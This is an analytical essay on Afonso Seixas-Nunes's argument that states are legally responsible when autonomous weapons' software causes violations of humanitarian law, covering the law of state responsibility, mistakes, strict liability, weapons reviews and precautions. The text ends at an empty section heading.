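# Afonso Seixas-Nunes on state responsibility for harms caused by autonomous weapons

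## Malfunctions, accidents and errors in autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system finds, chooses and attacks targets on its own once someone has switched it on. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to such weapons as it does to any other. It forbids attacks on civilians, and responsibility for a breach normally falls on the soldier who fired, the commander who gave the order, or the state whose army they serve in. Responsibility is harder to assign with an autonomous weapon because no person picks the individual target. States have debated this since 2014 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They have not yet agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but in 2019 their group of experts adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility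 for decisions to use a weapon.

Afonso Seixas-Nunes, a Portuguese Jesuit priest who teaches the laws of armed conflict at Boston College Law School, argues that under existing law, the state that deployed an autonomous weapon is responsible when the software alone causes a violation. He first made the case in his doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), and then in the Brooklyn Journal of International Law, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap* (2021). In 2022 he published a book, *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and a shorter article for a Portuguese defence journal, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States*, which is mostly about the guilt of designers and programmers. He divides violations into malfunctions, accidents and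 errors, and holds the state alone responsible for errors.

### A weapon that adapts

Seixas-Nunes defines an autonomous weapon system as one that humans design and program for a particular mission, that can adapt, and that can "identify, select and engage military targets without human intervention". The United States Department of Defense does not require adaptation. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Its definition therefore covers the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals. Seixas-Nunes considers these only automated, because they follow fixed rules to attack a type of target that someone chose in advance. An adaptive weapon gathers new data after activation and adjusts to the battlefield while pursuing the goal that humans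 gave it.

Whether any autonomous weapon exists depends on how strictly one reads the definition, and Seixas-Nunes has taken both positions. In April 2022 he called autonomous weapons "now a reality", citing Turkish, Israeli and Russian drones as examples. In a blog post that July, *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (2022), he wrote that they did not yet exist.

Some scholars have proposed that the law treat autonomous weapons as new agents on the battlefield, somewhere between a weapon and a combatant. Seixas-Nunes rejects this. In a 2022 book chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and 'Autonomy'*, he complains of a "misappropriation of language". Autonomy in law and philosophy means something like self-government, whereas in a machine it means only the capacity to carry out tasks without supervision. He also rejects an argument from the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se* (whoever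 acts through another acts himself), which would make the weapon a kind of delegate. Delegation needs a second agent to receive the task, and a device that pursues a goal preset by its makers is hardly one. Because the system is a weapon rather than an agent, blame cannot stop at the machine and must fall on people or a state.

The difficulty lies in the software. Seixas-Nunes expects autonomous weapons to run on neural networks, programs made up of layers of simple units with numerical weights on the connections between them. Engineers don't write rules for what a tank looks like; they feed the network many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network uses statistical associations to predict a label from the data, without any model of cause. Seixas-Nunes concludes that the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable, because nobody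 can foretell how the layers will process a new input. He also concludes that the network is opaque, because an observer can see the inputs and outputs but not how one produced the other, which is why engineers call it a black box. These properties make it hard to judge the risk before an attack and hard for a court to establish what happened afterwards.

Seixas-Nunes overstates his case when he writes in the July post that neural networks are unpredictable "by definition". A trained network whose weights stay fixed will generally give the same output for the same input, and testers can measure how often it is wrong on a given set of images. But they cannot measure how often it will be wrong on inputs unlike any they collected, and such inputs are common in war. A weapon that kept learning during its mission, as he envisages, would be even harder to vouch for, because its software would have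 changed between passing the tests and carrying out the strike.

### The responsibility gap, and a bus

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does something its operators could not have predicted and nobody can justly be blamed. Human Rights Watch (2015) made the same case about weapons, arguing that putting a machine on trial would not serve the aims of deterrence and retribution, and that legal obstacles would probably protect the operators, commanders and programmers involved. It added that even a successful prosecution might not deter future harm or give victims justice.

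Most of those obstacles concern a person's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and a programmer who wanted the weapon to hit tanks did not intend it to hit anything else. Holding commanders liable is also difficult. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, they are liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. But Alessandra Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between two individuals, and that control over a weapon differs from control over a subordinate.

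Seixas-Nunes argues that the responsibility gap disappears once one asks what went wrong. For example, a drone sent to strike armoured vehicles along a stretch of road might destroy a civilian bus.

Suppose one of the hinged flaps that steer a drone, called a control surface, jams in flight and the drone hits a bus instead of a tank. Seixas-Nunes calls this a malfunction, a technical or hardware failure for which no individual is to blame. Malfunctions occur in all weapons, and lawyers have dealt with them before.

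Suppose instead that the flaps work, but a programmer noticed in trials that the software often classified long, flat-sided vehicles as troop carriers and released it anyway. This is an accident in a narrower sense than the everyday one, meaning a violation that results from human fault in design, programming, maintenance or command. The person at fault is responsible for it. A jammed flap would also be an accident if a mechanic had skipped the inspection that would have caught it.

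Seixas-Nunes describes an error as a case in which the system misinterprets incoming data, or for some other reason departs from its mission, and in which there is "no link whatsoever with human behaviour", only with the system's "reasoning". (The scare quotes are his and reflect his reservations about such language.) For example, a weapon with sound hardware and carefully written software that had passed every test could still misclassify a bus as an armoured vehicle because dust, low sun and luggage on the roof alter its outline. In *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the fifth chapter of his book, he attributes errors to "the deploying state alone". This attribution depends on the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility.

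### Who goes to prison for an accident

Seixas-Nunes thinks the present law is too lenient on accidents, the one category in which individuals face punishment. Criminal lawyers say that someone who aims at civilians has direct intent, and that someone who would rather spare them but knows their deaths are practically certain has oblique intent. They rank both above *dolus eventualis*, in which someone foresees that the crime might happen, accepts the risk and goes ahead. Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers consequences that the defendant means to cause or knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so it does not obviously cover those the defendant foresaw only as possible.

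The court's judges have disagreed about this. In an early ruling on the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, a pre-trial chamber accepted *dolus eventualis*. In 2009 a pre-trial chamber in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, held that Article 30 requires more, and the judges at Lubanga's later trial and appeal took the same stricter view. Seixas-Nunes wrote in July 2022 that the Lubanga case "opened the door" to *dolus eventualis*, but the court had rejected it by then. In the Portuguese article he takes the more considered position that states should amend the Rome Statute, and he ends by wondering whether they ever would.

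The amendment could decide the case of the programmer who knew about the slab-sided vehicles. The programmer did not want the drone to hit a bus and did not think it was certain to, which points to an acquittal under Article 30 as the court now reads it. Adding *dolus eventualis* to the statute would make a conviction possible.

The proposal does not, however, cover people who avoid learning about a risk, because *dolus eventualis* requires that the defendant actually foresaw it. According to *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), an article in International Law Studies, the unpredictable behaviour of modern AI gives users of autonomous weapons more opportunities to stay ignorant of the danger to civilians, even after an earlier strike has caused casualties. Seixas-Nunes writes of holding designers accountable for "lack of due care" in assessing risks, which sounds like negligence, but elsewhere he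 rules negligence out because Article 30 excludes it. In his terms, a careless programmer who foresaw no risk has therefore caused an accident and escapes criminal liability.

In later work on commanders, Seixas-Nunes warns against two kinds of scapegoating: blaming the machine, which leaves no one responsible, and blaming the commander for whatever the weapon does, on the ground that commanders are responsible for everything in the combat zone. He objects to convicting an officer of something that no one could have foreseen. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions) does require commanders to take "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. He takes this to include knowing the weapon's strengths and weaknesses well enough to judge when not to use it. He admits that this duty has limited force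 in a criminal court, because failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime.

Seixas-Nunes goes further with programmers, suggesting that whoever writes the algorithm for a mission has so much power over the attack that the law could treat that person as a de facto commander. This would make programmers easier to hold liable, because the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes they should have known about, a lower standard than intent and knowledge. But that rule covers crimes committed by a commander's subordinates, and Seixas-Nunes has consistently maintained that the weapon is not an agent, so a programmer in charge of only a weapon has no subordinates. Spadaro's objection about officers applies at least as strongly to programmers.

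### Can anyone tell an error from a fault?

All of this assumes that an investigator could tell from the wreck of the bus which kind of failure destroyed it. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, was replying to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller and does not discuss Seixas-Nunes. Heller had argued that soldiers already make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, so autonomous weapons (the "AWS" of the title) are a worry only if they widen the existing gap. Bo answers that human errors cannot be compared with machine errors as if they were separate, because in practice each contributes to the other.

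People label the training data, choose which features count and evaluate the result. When some kinds of data are missing, the output is skewed. Bo cites a study of three facial recognition programs that were all far more accurate on men's faces than on women's. Software can also influence human decisions. Bo quotes a press report in which a source said that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, a system used in Gaza, mostly to make sure that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a person authorises the strike, but a wrongful strike of that kind would be the result of both a software error and a reviewer's mistake.

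The same sort of question applies to the bus. An investigator could ask why the training set contained so few loaded buses, who chose the score above which the drone fires, and who decided that the test range looked enough like the road. Each answer leads to a person who made a choice. A scratched lens that blurred the image would add a malfunction to the same chain. None of these choices was necessarily careless, but they link the violation to human behaviour, and it is hard to think of a case with no such link at all.

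Seixas-Nunes more or less concedes this. In the same year as the book, he followed the legal scholar Tim McFarland in accepting that the behaviour of autonomous software is "ultimately dependent upon actions of people", notably its designer and operator. One of his main reasons for denying that the weapon is an agent is that humans design and program it, and he cannot rely on this there but disregard it when the software makes an error.

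It is also unclear what counts as foresight. Nobody on the team foresaw this particular bus, but any competent team knows that its software will eventually misclassify something, and the test report may even give a rate. If going ahead despite a foreseen risk is *dolus eventualis*, then releasing software with a known error rate begins to look criminal, and errors in general would have to be reclassified as accidents. Bo (2022), in a chapter on the programmers of autonomous cars and weapons, suggests that programmers may escape liability for risks inherent in the technology but may not for some foreseeable ones. That distinction helps a little, but inherent risks are often ones that everybody foresees in general terms. Bo also notes that states do not agree on how high an error rate is too high.

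Seixas-Nunes has a good reply, though he would have to give up some of his phrasing to make it. Someone can cause a harm without being at fault for it, as when a surgeon operates properly and still causes a death. The drone's designers helped to cause the deaths on the bus, as the makers of a weapon generally do when it kills, but they are not to blame if they took all the care that the law could reasonably require. An error would then be a violation for which no human is at fault, even if humans contributed to it. A known error rate need not make anyone a criminal either, because every attack carries some risk of a mistake, and Seixas-Nunes reserves punishment for those who disregard a substantial risk.

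On this reading the category survives, but it covers only the cases left after investigators have ruled out careless design, thin testing, bad maintenance and reckless command. The people best placed to help them do this work for the army or its suppliers. Seixas-Nunes proposes "factual algorithms", software that records which facts went into the weapon's decision. These would show how the network classified the bus, but not who skimped on the training data.

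There is still a case for keeping the category, and it rests partly on Bo's own evidence. In some aviation cases, as automated systems took over more of the flying, the pilot was still held responsible and, as the nearest human, was blamed for the technology's failures. Investigators of the bus case would be similarly inclined to blame whichever officer activated the drone, and a finding of error protects that officer. Bo would rather rethink the criminal law to fit shared control than accept a finding that no individual is guilty. In 2025 she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon that might show how judges would apply the law to shared control.

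If the state's responsibility depended on proof that the software alone caused the harm, the state could blame a careless programmer, and the programmer could blame the opacity of the software. The passengers' families would then have no one to hold responsible, which is the problem Seixas-Nunes set out to solve. His argument needs the state to be responsible for the harm to the bus passengers whether the cause was an error or an accident.

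## Attributing a software error to the deploying state

Under international law, a state can be responsible for a strike whether or not anyone committed a crime. The rules are in the ILC Articles, written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Governments and courts treat most of the Articles as custom that binds every state, even though they are not a treaty.

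Article 1 makes a state responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state, and Article 7 does so even when soldiers disobey orders. Article 31 obliges the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury it caused. Article 58 preserves the responsibility of individuals, so a state cannot avoid its own responsibility by blaming a guilty programmer.

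Article 91 of Additional Protocol I sets a separate rule for war. A party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands" and is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Article 91 closely follows a provision of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare that lawyers generally regard as customary international law.

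States accept that the general rules of state responsibility cover AI. The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) cites a 2017 report by the group of experts on autonomous weapons to support this, and the group repeated the point in 2022. But the agreed rule is that a state is responsible for every *wrongful* act it commits, which leaves open whether a software error is a wrongful act.

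### An argument by elimination

In the Brooklyn article, Seixas-Nunes reasons that errors are neither malfunctions nor the result of human fault, and that "therefore" the deploying state must answer for them. With the steps filled in from his other writings, the argument runs:

1. The weapon's software has caused a violation of international humanitarian law.
2. This was not a malfunction, because the hardware worked.
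3. No designer, programmer, technician or commander was at fault.
4. So no individual is responsible.
5. The weapon is not responsible either, because it is not an agent.
6. Someone must be responsible for every violation.
7. So the deploying state is responsible.

In his July 2022 post, Seixas-Nunes gives five reasons for the fourth step. The weapon will process data that neither the programmer nor the commander has seen. The volume and speed of that processing will be too great for any operator to follow. Nobody will have the intent that criminal law requires. The network's workings are opaque and its behaviour is unpredictable. The operator may have no control once the weapon is active. All five are reasons for acquitting individuals, and they support holding the state responsible only by elimination.

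He never quite states the sixth step. He comes closest when he quotes the International Court of Justice, which held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. But the fact that a rule applies to a weapon does not mean that every harm the weapon causes breaches the rule.

Elimination is also an odd way to establish a state's responsibility. Under Article 58, a state and an individual can both be responsible, so the programmer's guilt or innocence does not settle whether the state is responsible. The third and fourth steps explain only why the state would be the sole responsible party. In the introduction to his book, Seixas-Nunes claims that treaties and custom already offer "ample grounds" for holding the state directly responsible, and the book later cites Articles 1, 2 and 4. Those articles require attribution and breach,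 but the argument by elimination proves neither and assumes the breach in its first step.

### What the state did

Seixas-Nunes's claim that an error has no link with human behaviour makes the error difficult to attribute to a state. According to the commission's commentary on Article 2, a state acts only through what people do or fail to do. If an error had no such link, there would be no conduct to attribute to the state under Article 4, and neither the state nor anyone else would be responsible.

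Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, accepts that responsibility requires human conduct, and finds that conduct further up the chain of command. When a weapon runs on its own after activation, she looks to the people who decided to deploy it and set the limits within which it could attack. If an operator formally approves each target but the software works too fast for the approval to mean much, she would look to the officials who chose to adopt the system. In the case of the bus, the relevant conduct would be the officers' decision to send the drone to that stretch of road to look for armoured vehicles.

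This also deals with accidents caused by careless programming. A programmer who works for a private contractor is not an organ of the state, and lawyers could dispute whether some other article attributes that carelessness to the state. They do not need to settle that question if the officer who launched the drone was a member of the armed forces.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, argues that the person who uses the weapon carries out the attack, even in an "unintended engagement", the Pentagon's term for a strike on something the operator did not mean to hit. She calls attribution to the state "unquestionable" and warns that denying it could make it all but impossible to establish that a state had violated the laws of war. A sceptic could accept that consequence and still deny attribution. Her account of the user's act is more persuasive. When an artillery shell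 lands on the wrong house, lawyers examine the conduct of the gun crew that fired it, not of the shell.

Whether the attributed act appears unlawful depends largely on how one describes it. A decision to send a drone to a road may have been lawful when the officer made it, but an attack on a bus full of civilians looks like a violation. Boutin starts from the decision and Gaeta from the attack, so Gaeta's account is more useful to Seixas-Nunes.

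Boutin adds that the human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, disagrees, and the commission's commentary supports her, because under it attribution rests on legal criteria and not merely on factual causation. The dispute makes little difference in the bus example. Causation still matters under Article 31, which limits reparation to injury that the wrongful act caused, but the passengers would be alive if nobody had launched the drone.

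Pacholska agrees that under present law the commander's decision to use the weapon is enough, but she worries about fairness to the commander. A complex weapon might pass its legal review, be used in conditions just like those of the tests, and still attack civilians. If the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander faces discipline or even prosecution for something nobody could have prevented. Pacholska therefore suggests that if states ever field fully autonomous weapons, by which she means machines that can rewrite their own rules of operation, lawyers might treat these weapons like state organs and attribute their conduct directly to the state.

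She cites as precedent a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". The judges had humans in mind, but she sees nothing in the definition that rules out objects. She stresses that the weapon would not gain legal personality, and that no one has yet tried the idea in practice. Boutin considers something similar for future machines that are no longer under human control, but worries that it would support the view that machines are moral agents. Seixas-Nunes could hardly adopt the idea, because he argues throughout that the weapon is not an agent.

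The proposal may also be unnecessary, because a state can breach an obligation through an officer who did nothing blameworthy if the obligation does not depend on what the officer intended or believed. If it does, treating the drone as a state organ adds a difficulty, because a court would have to decide what the drone believed about the bus.

### Whether hitting the bus was a breach

Under Additional Protocol I, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". This rule is the core of the principle of distinction, the duty to tell civilians from military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who attacks civilians by honest mistake violates the rule.

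On the objective reading, the state is in breach because the missile was aimed at a civilian bus, regardless of what the attacker believed. Supporters of this reading point out that the word "wilfully" appears in the protocol's definition of grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute, but not in its basic rule. On the subjective reading, making civilians the object of an attack implies some intent to attack them, and an honest and reasonable mistake removes that intent.

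Pacholska illustrates the subjective reading with an example in which villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack at night and approach a military base. The base's automated defences flag them as a threat, the villagers ignore the warning lights and sirens, and human sentries confirm that they look hostile. The commander gives the order to fire. If the commander had no other feasible way to check, Pacholska finds it "defensible" to say there was no breach. She adds that it does not matter whether the false information came from software or the sentries.

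She acknowledges that her evidence is thin. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling that had destroyed civilian property, because it saw no sign of an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks, though the case was about arms exports and its outcome depended little on that point. Israel, New Zealand and the United States, in official positions or military manuals, judge commanders by their intent or by what they honestly believed. New Zealand's manual states that a decision is not unlawful if a place honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian.

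The Eritrean ruling supports her argument less than it appears to. The commission gave indiscriminate attacks as an example of other unlawful conduct, so it did not treat intent as the only thing that mattered. The case also involved shelling that may have hit civilian property while aimed at something else, not a gunner who mistook a house for a bunker.

Compensation payments are also a poor guide to whether states regard honest mistakes as violations. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Eight years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility. Seixas-Nunes discusses the case in his book's section on errors. Some scholars infer from such payments that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska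 disagrees, because states also pay without admitting legal responsibility after strikes that were plainly unlawful.

The law on when states may use force against each other is a useful comparison. States accused of unlawful force often plead misidentification. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), such pleas fail because legality depends on objective facts. It cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1986 that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects". However, the court was distinguishing grave uses of force from lesser ones and did not rule on honest mistakes.

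A better argument for the same conclusion is that the ILC Articles list six circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act, such as consent and self-defence, and mistake is not among them. A mistake therefore helps a state only when the rule it is accused of breaking makes belief relevant. Suppose the drone had strayed across a border and hit a bus in a neutral country. The deploying state would find it very hard to deny that it had violated that country's territory, however honest the mistake. Yet on the subjective reading of distinction, the same error might not be a breach if it killed bus passengers without the drone crossing the border.

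The subjective reading is a serious problem for Seixas-Nunes because it excuses mistakes made without fault, and he defines an error as a violation without human fault. The more convincingly a state shows that its programmers tested well and its commander took every precaution, the closer it comes to showing that no violation occurred. No one would then be legally responsible for the strike on the bus, and the responsibility gap would return. Accidents are less of a problem. If a careless commander sent out a drone known to confuse buses with troop carriers, the mistake was not reasonable, and the state is responsible on either reading.

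One solution is to treat the use of the weapon itself as a failure of precaution. Pacholska does this in a second version of her story, in which the defence system fires at the villagers without human approval. She finds a clear breach because the commander had not done everything feasible to verify the target. But sentries were available to check the target, as the first version shows. A drone far from the nearest soldier may have nobody to do this, and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. She also endorses the view that commanders cannot meet their obligations if they cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets. Read strictly, that would rule out most weapons. In any case, a commander who broke the duty of precaution was careless, so Seixas-Nunes would have to call the result an accident, not an error.

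A more promising reply is that the excuse of honest mistake fits autonomous weapons badly. It protects someone who looked at a target and reasonably misjudged it. Under the American manual, for example, commanders must decide in good faith, on the information they have, whether a target is a military objective. Nobody made that decision about the bus. The commander believed that the drone was reliable and that armoured vehicles used the road, but had no belief about this vehicle. The state would answer that the commander had approved a class of targets in advance and was entitled to trust the tests. No court has decided between these positions. But unlike the argument by elimination, the reply gives Seixas-Nunes a reason to treat software errors differently from soldiers' mistakes.

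### Force majeure

Even if a court finds a breach, the state may plead force majeure, which Article 23 of the ILC Articles defines as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. The standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

Seixas-Nunes needs his second step because of this defence. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, and have traditionally not counted harm from a technical error as a breach. If misclassifying a bus were just another technical failure, the state could use the same excuses. She considers it unwise to put every failure of military AI in that category.

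Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, takes a stricter view of malfunctions. She imagines a weapon that a government deploys to save lives but that starts attacking everyone, including civilians. She writes that denying responsibility altogether would be a weak argument, because a state is always responsible under humanitarian law for its own weapons' malfunctions. That leaves force majeure as a possible defence.

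A defence of force majeure should rarely succeed for a software error. The state was not forced to send the drone and could have complied with the law by keeping it on the ground. Article 23 also rules out the defence when the situation is due to the state's own conduct. A state that fields software it knows to be unpredictable can hardly claim that a wrong prediction was unforeseen, even if nobody foresaw that particular error. A flap that jams despite proper maintenance is a closer case, although armies know that flaps sometimes jam too.

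### Liability without a breach

Strict liability would remove all these difficulties about mistake, because a state would have to pay for any harm its autonomous weapons did to civilians. It differs from responsibility under the ILC Articles, where, as Boutin points out, damage without a breach has no consequences.

In the Space Liability Convention of 1972, states accepted strict liability for some damage caused by spacecraft. A state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liability for damage in space requires fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada invoked the convention, which did not require it to show that a Soviet engineer had been careless, and claimed about six million Canadian dollars. The Soviet Union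 settled for three million in 1981.

A similar treaty for autonomous weapons would suit Seixas-Nunes's idea of an error well. The families of the bus passengers would have to prove only that the drone killed their relatives and which state had deployed it. They would not need to know how the network had classified the bus, or whether anybody had skimped on the training data. Seixas-Nunes discusses the space convention in his book, but it applies only to space objects. Pacholska observes that no general rule makes states responsible for their inanimate objects. Boutin observes that strict liability for military AI would require new law, which states could negotiate at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

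The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *War torts*. She expects autonomous weapons to cause serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks no one should face criminal liability in such cases. Her remedy borrows from domestic tort law, under which people who cause harm must compensate the victims even if they committed no crime. States would be liable for "war torts", which she defined in 2016 as serious violations of humanitarian law. Because that definition requires a violation, the dispute over honest mistakes could arise again. She has since proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war, which would avoid the dispute but cost them far more.

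Strict liability also has a drawback for victims. A state that owes money for a lawful activity can pay and keep using the same drone, whereas a state that commits a wrongful act must stop it and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. Seixas-Nunes wants to establish that the state broke the law, not just that it owes money, and he maintains that existing law is enough to do so. For errors, existing law is enough only if the ban on attacking civilians is objective, or if courts refuse to extend the excuse of honest mistake to a commander who never saw the target.

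## Due diligence before and during deployment

If a court decides the strike on the bus was an honest mistake and therefore lawful, the passengers' families can still ask what the state did in the months before it. Several rules of humanitarian law oblige states to prepare their forces and weapons for lawful use. Lawyers assess whether a state has met these obligations using the standard of due diligence, a standard of conduct that requires the state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, but not to succeed in preventing it.

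A duty to achieve a result is stricter than a duty of due diligence. A state that has promised not to torture prisoners breaks its promise as soon as one of its guards tortures someone, however well it trained the guard, but it breaks a promise to protect foreign embassies from rioters only if it did less than it reasonably could. An early due diligence case concerned the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. In 1872 arbitrators held that Britain, a neutral, had not used due diligence to stop the ship, and that a neutral's care must be in proportion to the risk that its failure would create for either side in the war. By the same reasoning, a state should test an unpredictable drone more thoroughly than a rifle.

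The ILC Articles contain no provision on due diligence. They set out secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what it then owes. Due diligence usually comes from primary rules, which set out what states must do. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes making it a secondary rule as well. The International Law Commission considered this idea but left it out of its final text. The rule would help decide when a state is responsible for the conduct of people who do not act for it. It would matter little for the drone, because the officers who launch it act for the state.

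### Respecting the law and ensuring respect

In the Brooklyn article, Seixas-Nunes finds duties of due diligence in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and in Common Article 1 of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions. The latter obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions in all circumstances. In the Portuguese article, he argues that ensuring respect requires a state to take active steps, beyond not encouraging violations, above all by instructing its commanders in the laws of war, whatever weapons they will use. He cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1986 that the duty comes from general principles of humanitarian law as well as from the conventions.

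In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) distinguish between respecting the law and ensuring respect for it. A state respects the law by obeying every rule that binds it. Ensuring respect is, according to several authorities they cite, a matter of due diligence. Lawyers agree that a state must ensure that its own forces respect the law, but disagree on whether it must also ensure that other states do. If it must, a state that sold the drone to an ally would have to take some care over how the ally used it.

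Common Article 1 is of limited use in the bus example because it refers to "the present Convention", and the 1949 conventions mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The rules on choosing targets come from Additional Protocol I and customary law. Article 1 of the protocol repeats the duty for states that have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not, so anyone invoking the duty against them over a targeting mistake would have to rely on customary law.

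If a weapon's software adapts, the state would have to keep ensuring respect for humanitarian law after the weapon is delivered. The army would need to record each change to the drone's software, report misidentified vehicles to the engineers, and give someone the authority to ground the fleet.

### Reviewing software that changes

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. In "Scapegoats!", a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Seixas-Nunes adds that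 commanders should learn from the review how the weapon works and when using it could lead to violations.

Bo and colleagues suggest that nobody can say in the abstract whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate. Suppose, for example, that the drone recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. On a road with 100 armoured vehicles and no civilians, it would miss five targets and attack no civilian vehicles. On a road with 20 armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones, it would pick out 19 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. A useful review would therefore have to specify where and when commanders may use the drone, as well as how accurate it is.

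Some adaptive drones might choose new routes or adjust their sensors while the trained network stays fixed. Reviewers can test that behaviour in a range of conditions. For weapons that keep learning, Bo and colleagues expect more frequent and perhaps continuous reviews. They report some agreement that a change needs a new review if it affects how humanitarian law applies, but no settled way to recognise such a change.

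The simplest solution is to freeze the weights before each mission and retest the software whenever engineers retrain it. A state that wanted its drone to learn in flight would have to show in advance that nothing the drone could learn would make its use unlawful, which would be very hard with a neural network.

Article 36 binds only parties to Additional Protocol I, and Bo and colleagues do not count the duty to review weapons as customary law. The group of experts on autonomous weapons endorsed reviews in its 2019 principles, but those are not binding. States have agreed on few if any standards for conducting a review, so it is hard to show that a particular review was inadequate.

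### Precautions and the exchange with Jensen

Article 57 applies a similar standard of care to individual attacks, and its main rules bind all states as customary law. Those who plan or decide on an attack must choose their methods with care, do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances.

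With an autonomous drone, people have to take much of this care in advance. Seixas-Nunes points out that the commander may have neither the information nor the time to cancel an attack. Limits set beforehand can partly make up for this. He cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a set time and area, or else stop or seek further input from an operator. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009, had limits of this kind. It attacked only where it found particular industrial software, and it had an expiry date. But a program can recognise such software more easily than a drone can recognise an armoured vehicle through dust.

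If much of the care comes before the attack, the law must settle who owes it. In 2020 the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued that "those who plan or decide" includes people at every level of command and decision making, especially those who order autonomous systems into battle. Seixas-Nunes first calls this debatable, citing the protocol's drafting history and the separate rules on commanders' responsibility. A page later he calls Jensen "correct" to extend Article 57 to everyone who designs or programs a weapon for a specific mission. The passage he quotes does not mention programmers, so he seems to go further than Jensen does there. He reasons that commanders will need designers and programmers to explain what the system can do.

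The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows why it is attractive to look beyond whoever releases the weapon. A committee that examined NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal attributed the misidentification to inadequate databases and the mistaken assumption that they were accurate. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

Seixas-Nunes's phrase "for a specific mission" sets a sensible limit. A programmer who sets up the drone to attack vehicles on a particular road is helping to plan the attack, unlike an engineer who trained the network years earlier, whose work the weapons review has to cover. Bo and colleagues treat the question of when Article 57 starts to apply as unsettled, but they note that the duty of constant care covers "the conduct of military operations" and not just attacks, which favours an early start.

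Seixas-Nunes rejects Jensen's further claim that "military operators must ensure that the autonomous system can exercise constant care" because it treats the weapon as an agent. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Jensen could say that operators must ensure the drone protects civilians well enough. But Jensen also holds that the law requires the best possible application of its rules, not necessarily the best *human* application. On that view, a drone might satisfy Article 57 with nobody watching it if it spared more civilians than a pilot would. Seixas-Nunes would still ask who had judged the drone suitable for that road on that day.

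### What commanders and programmers must learn

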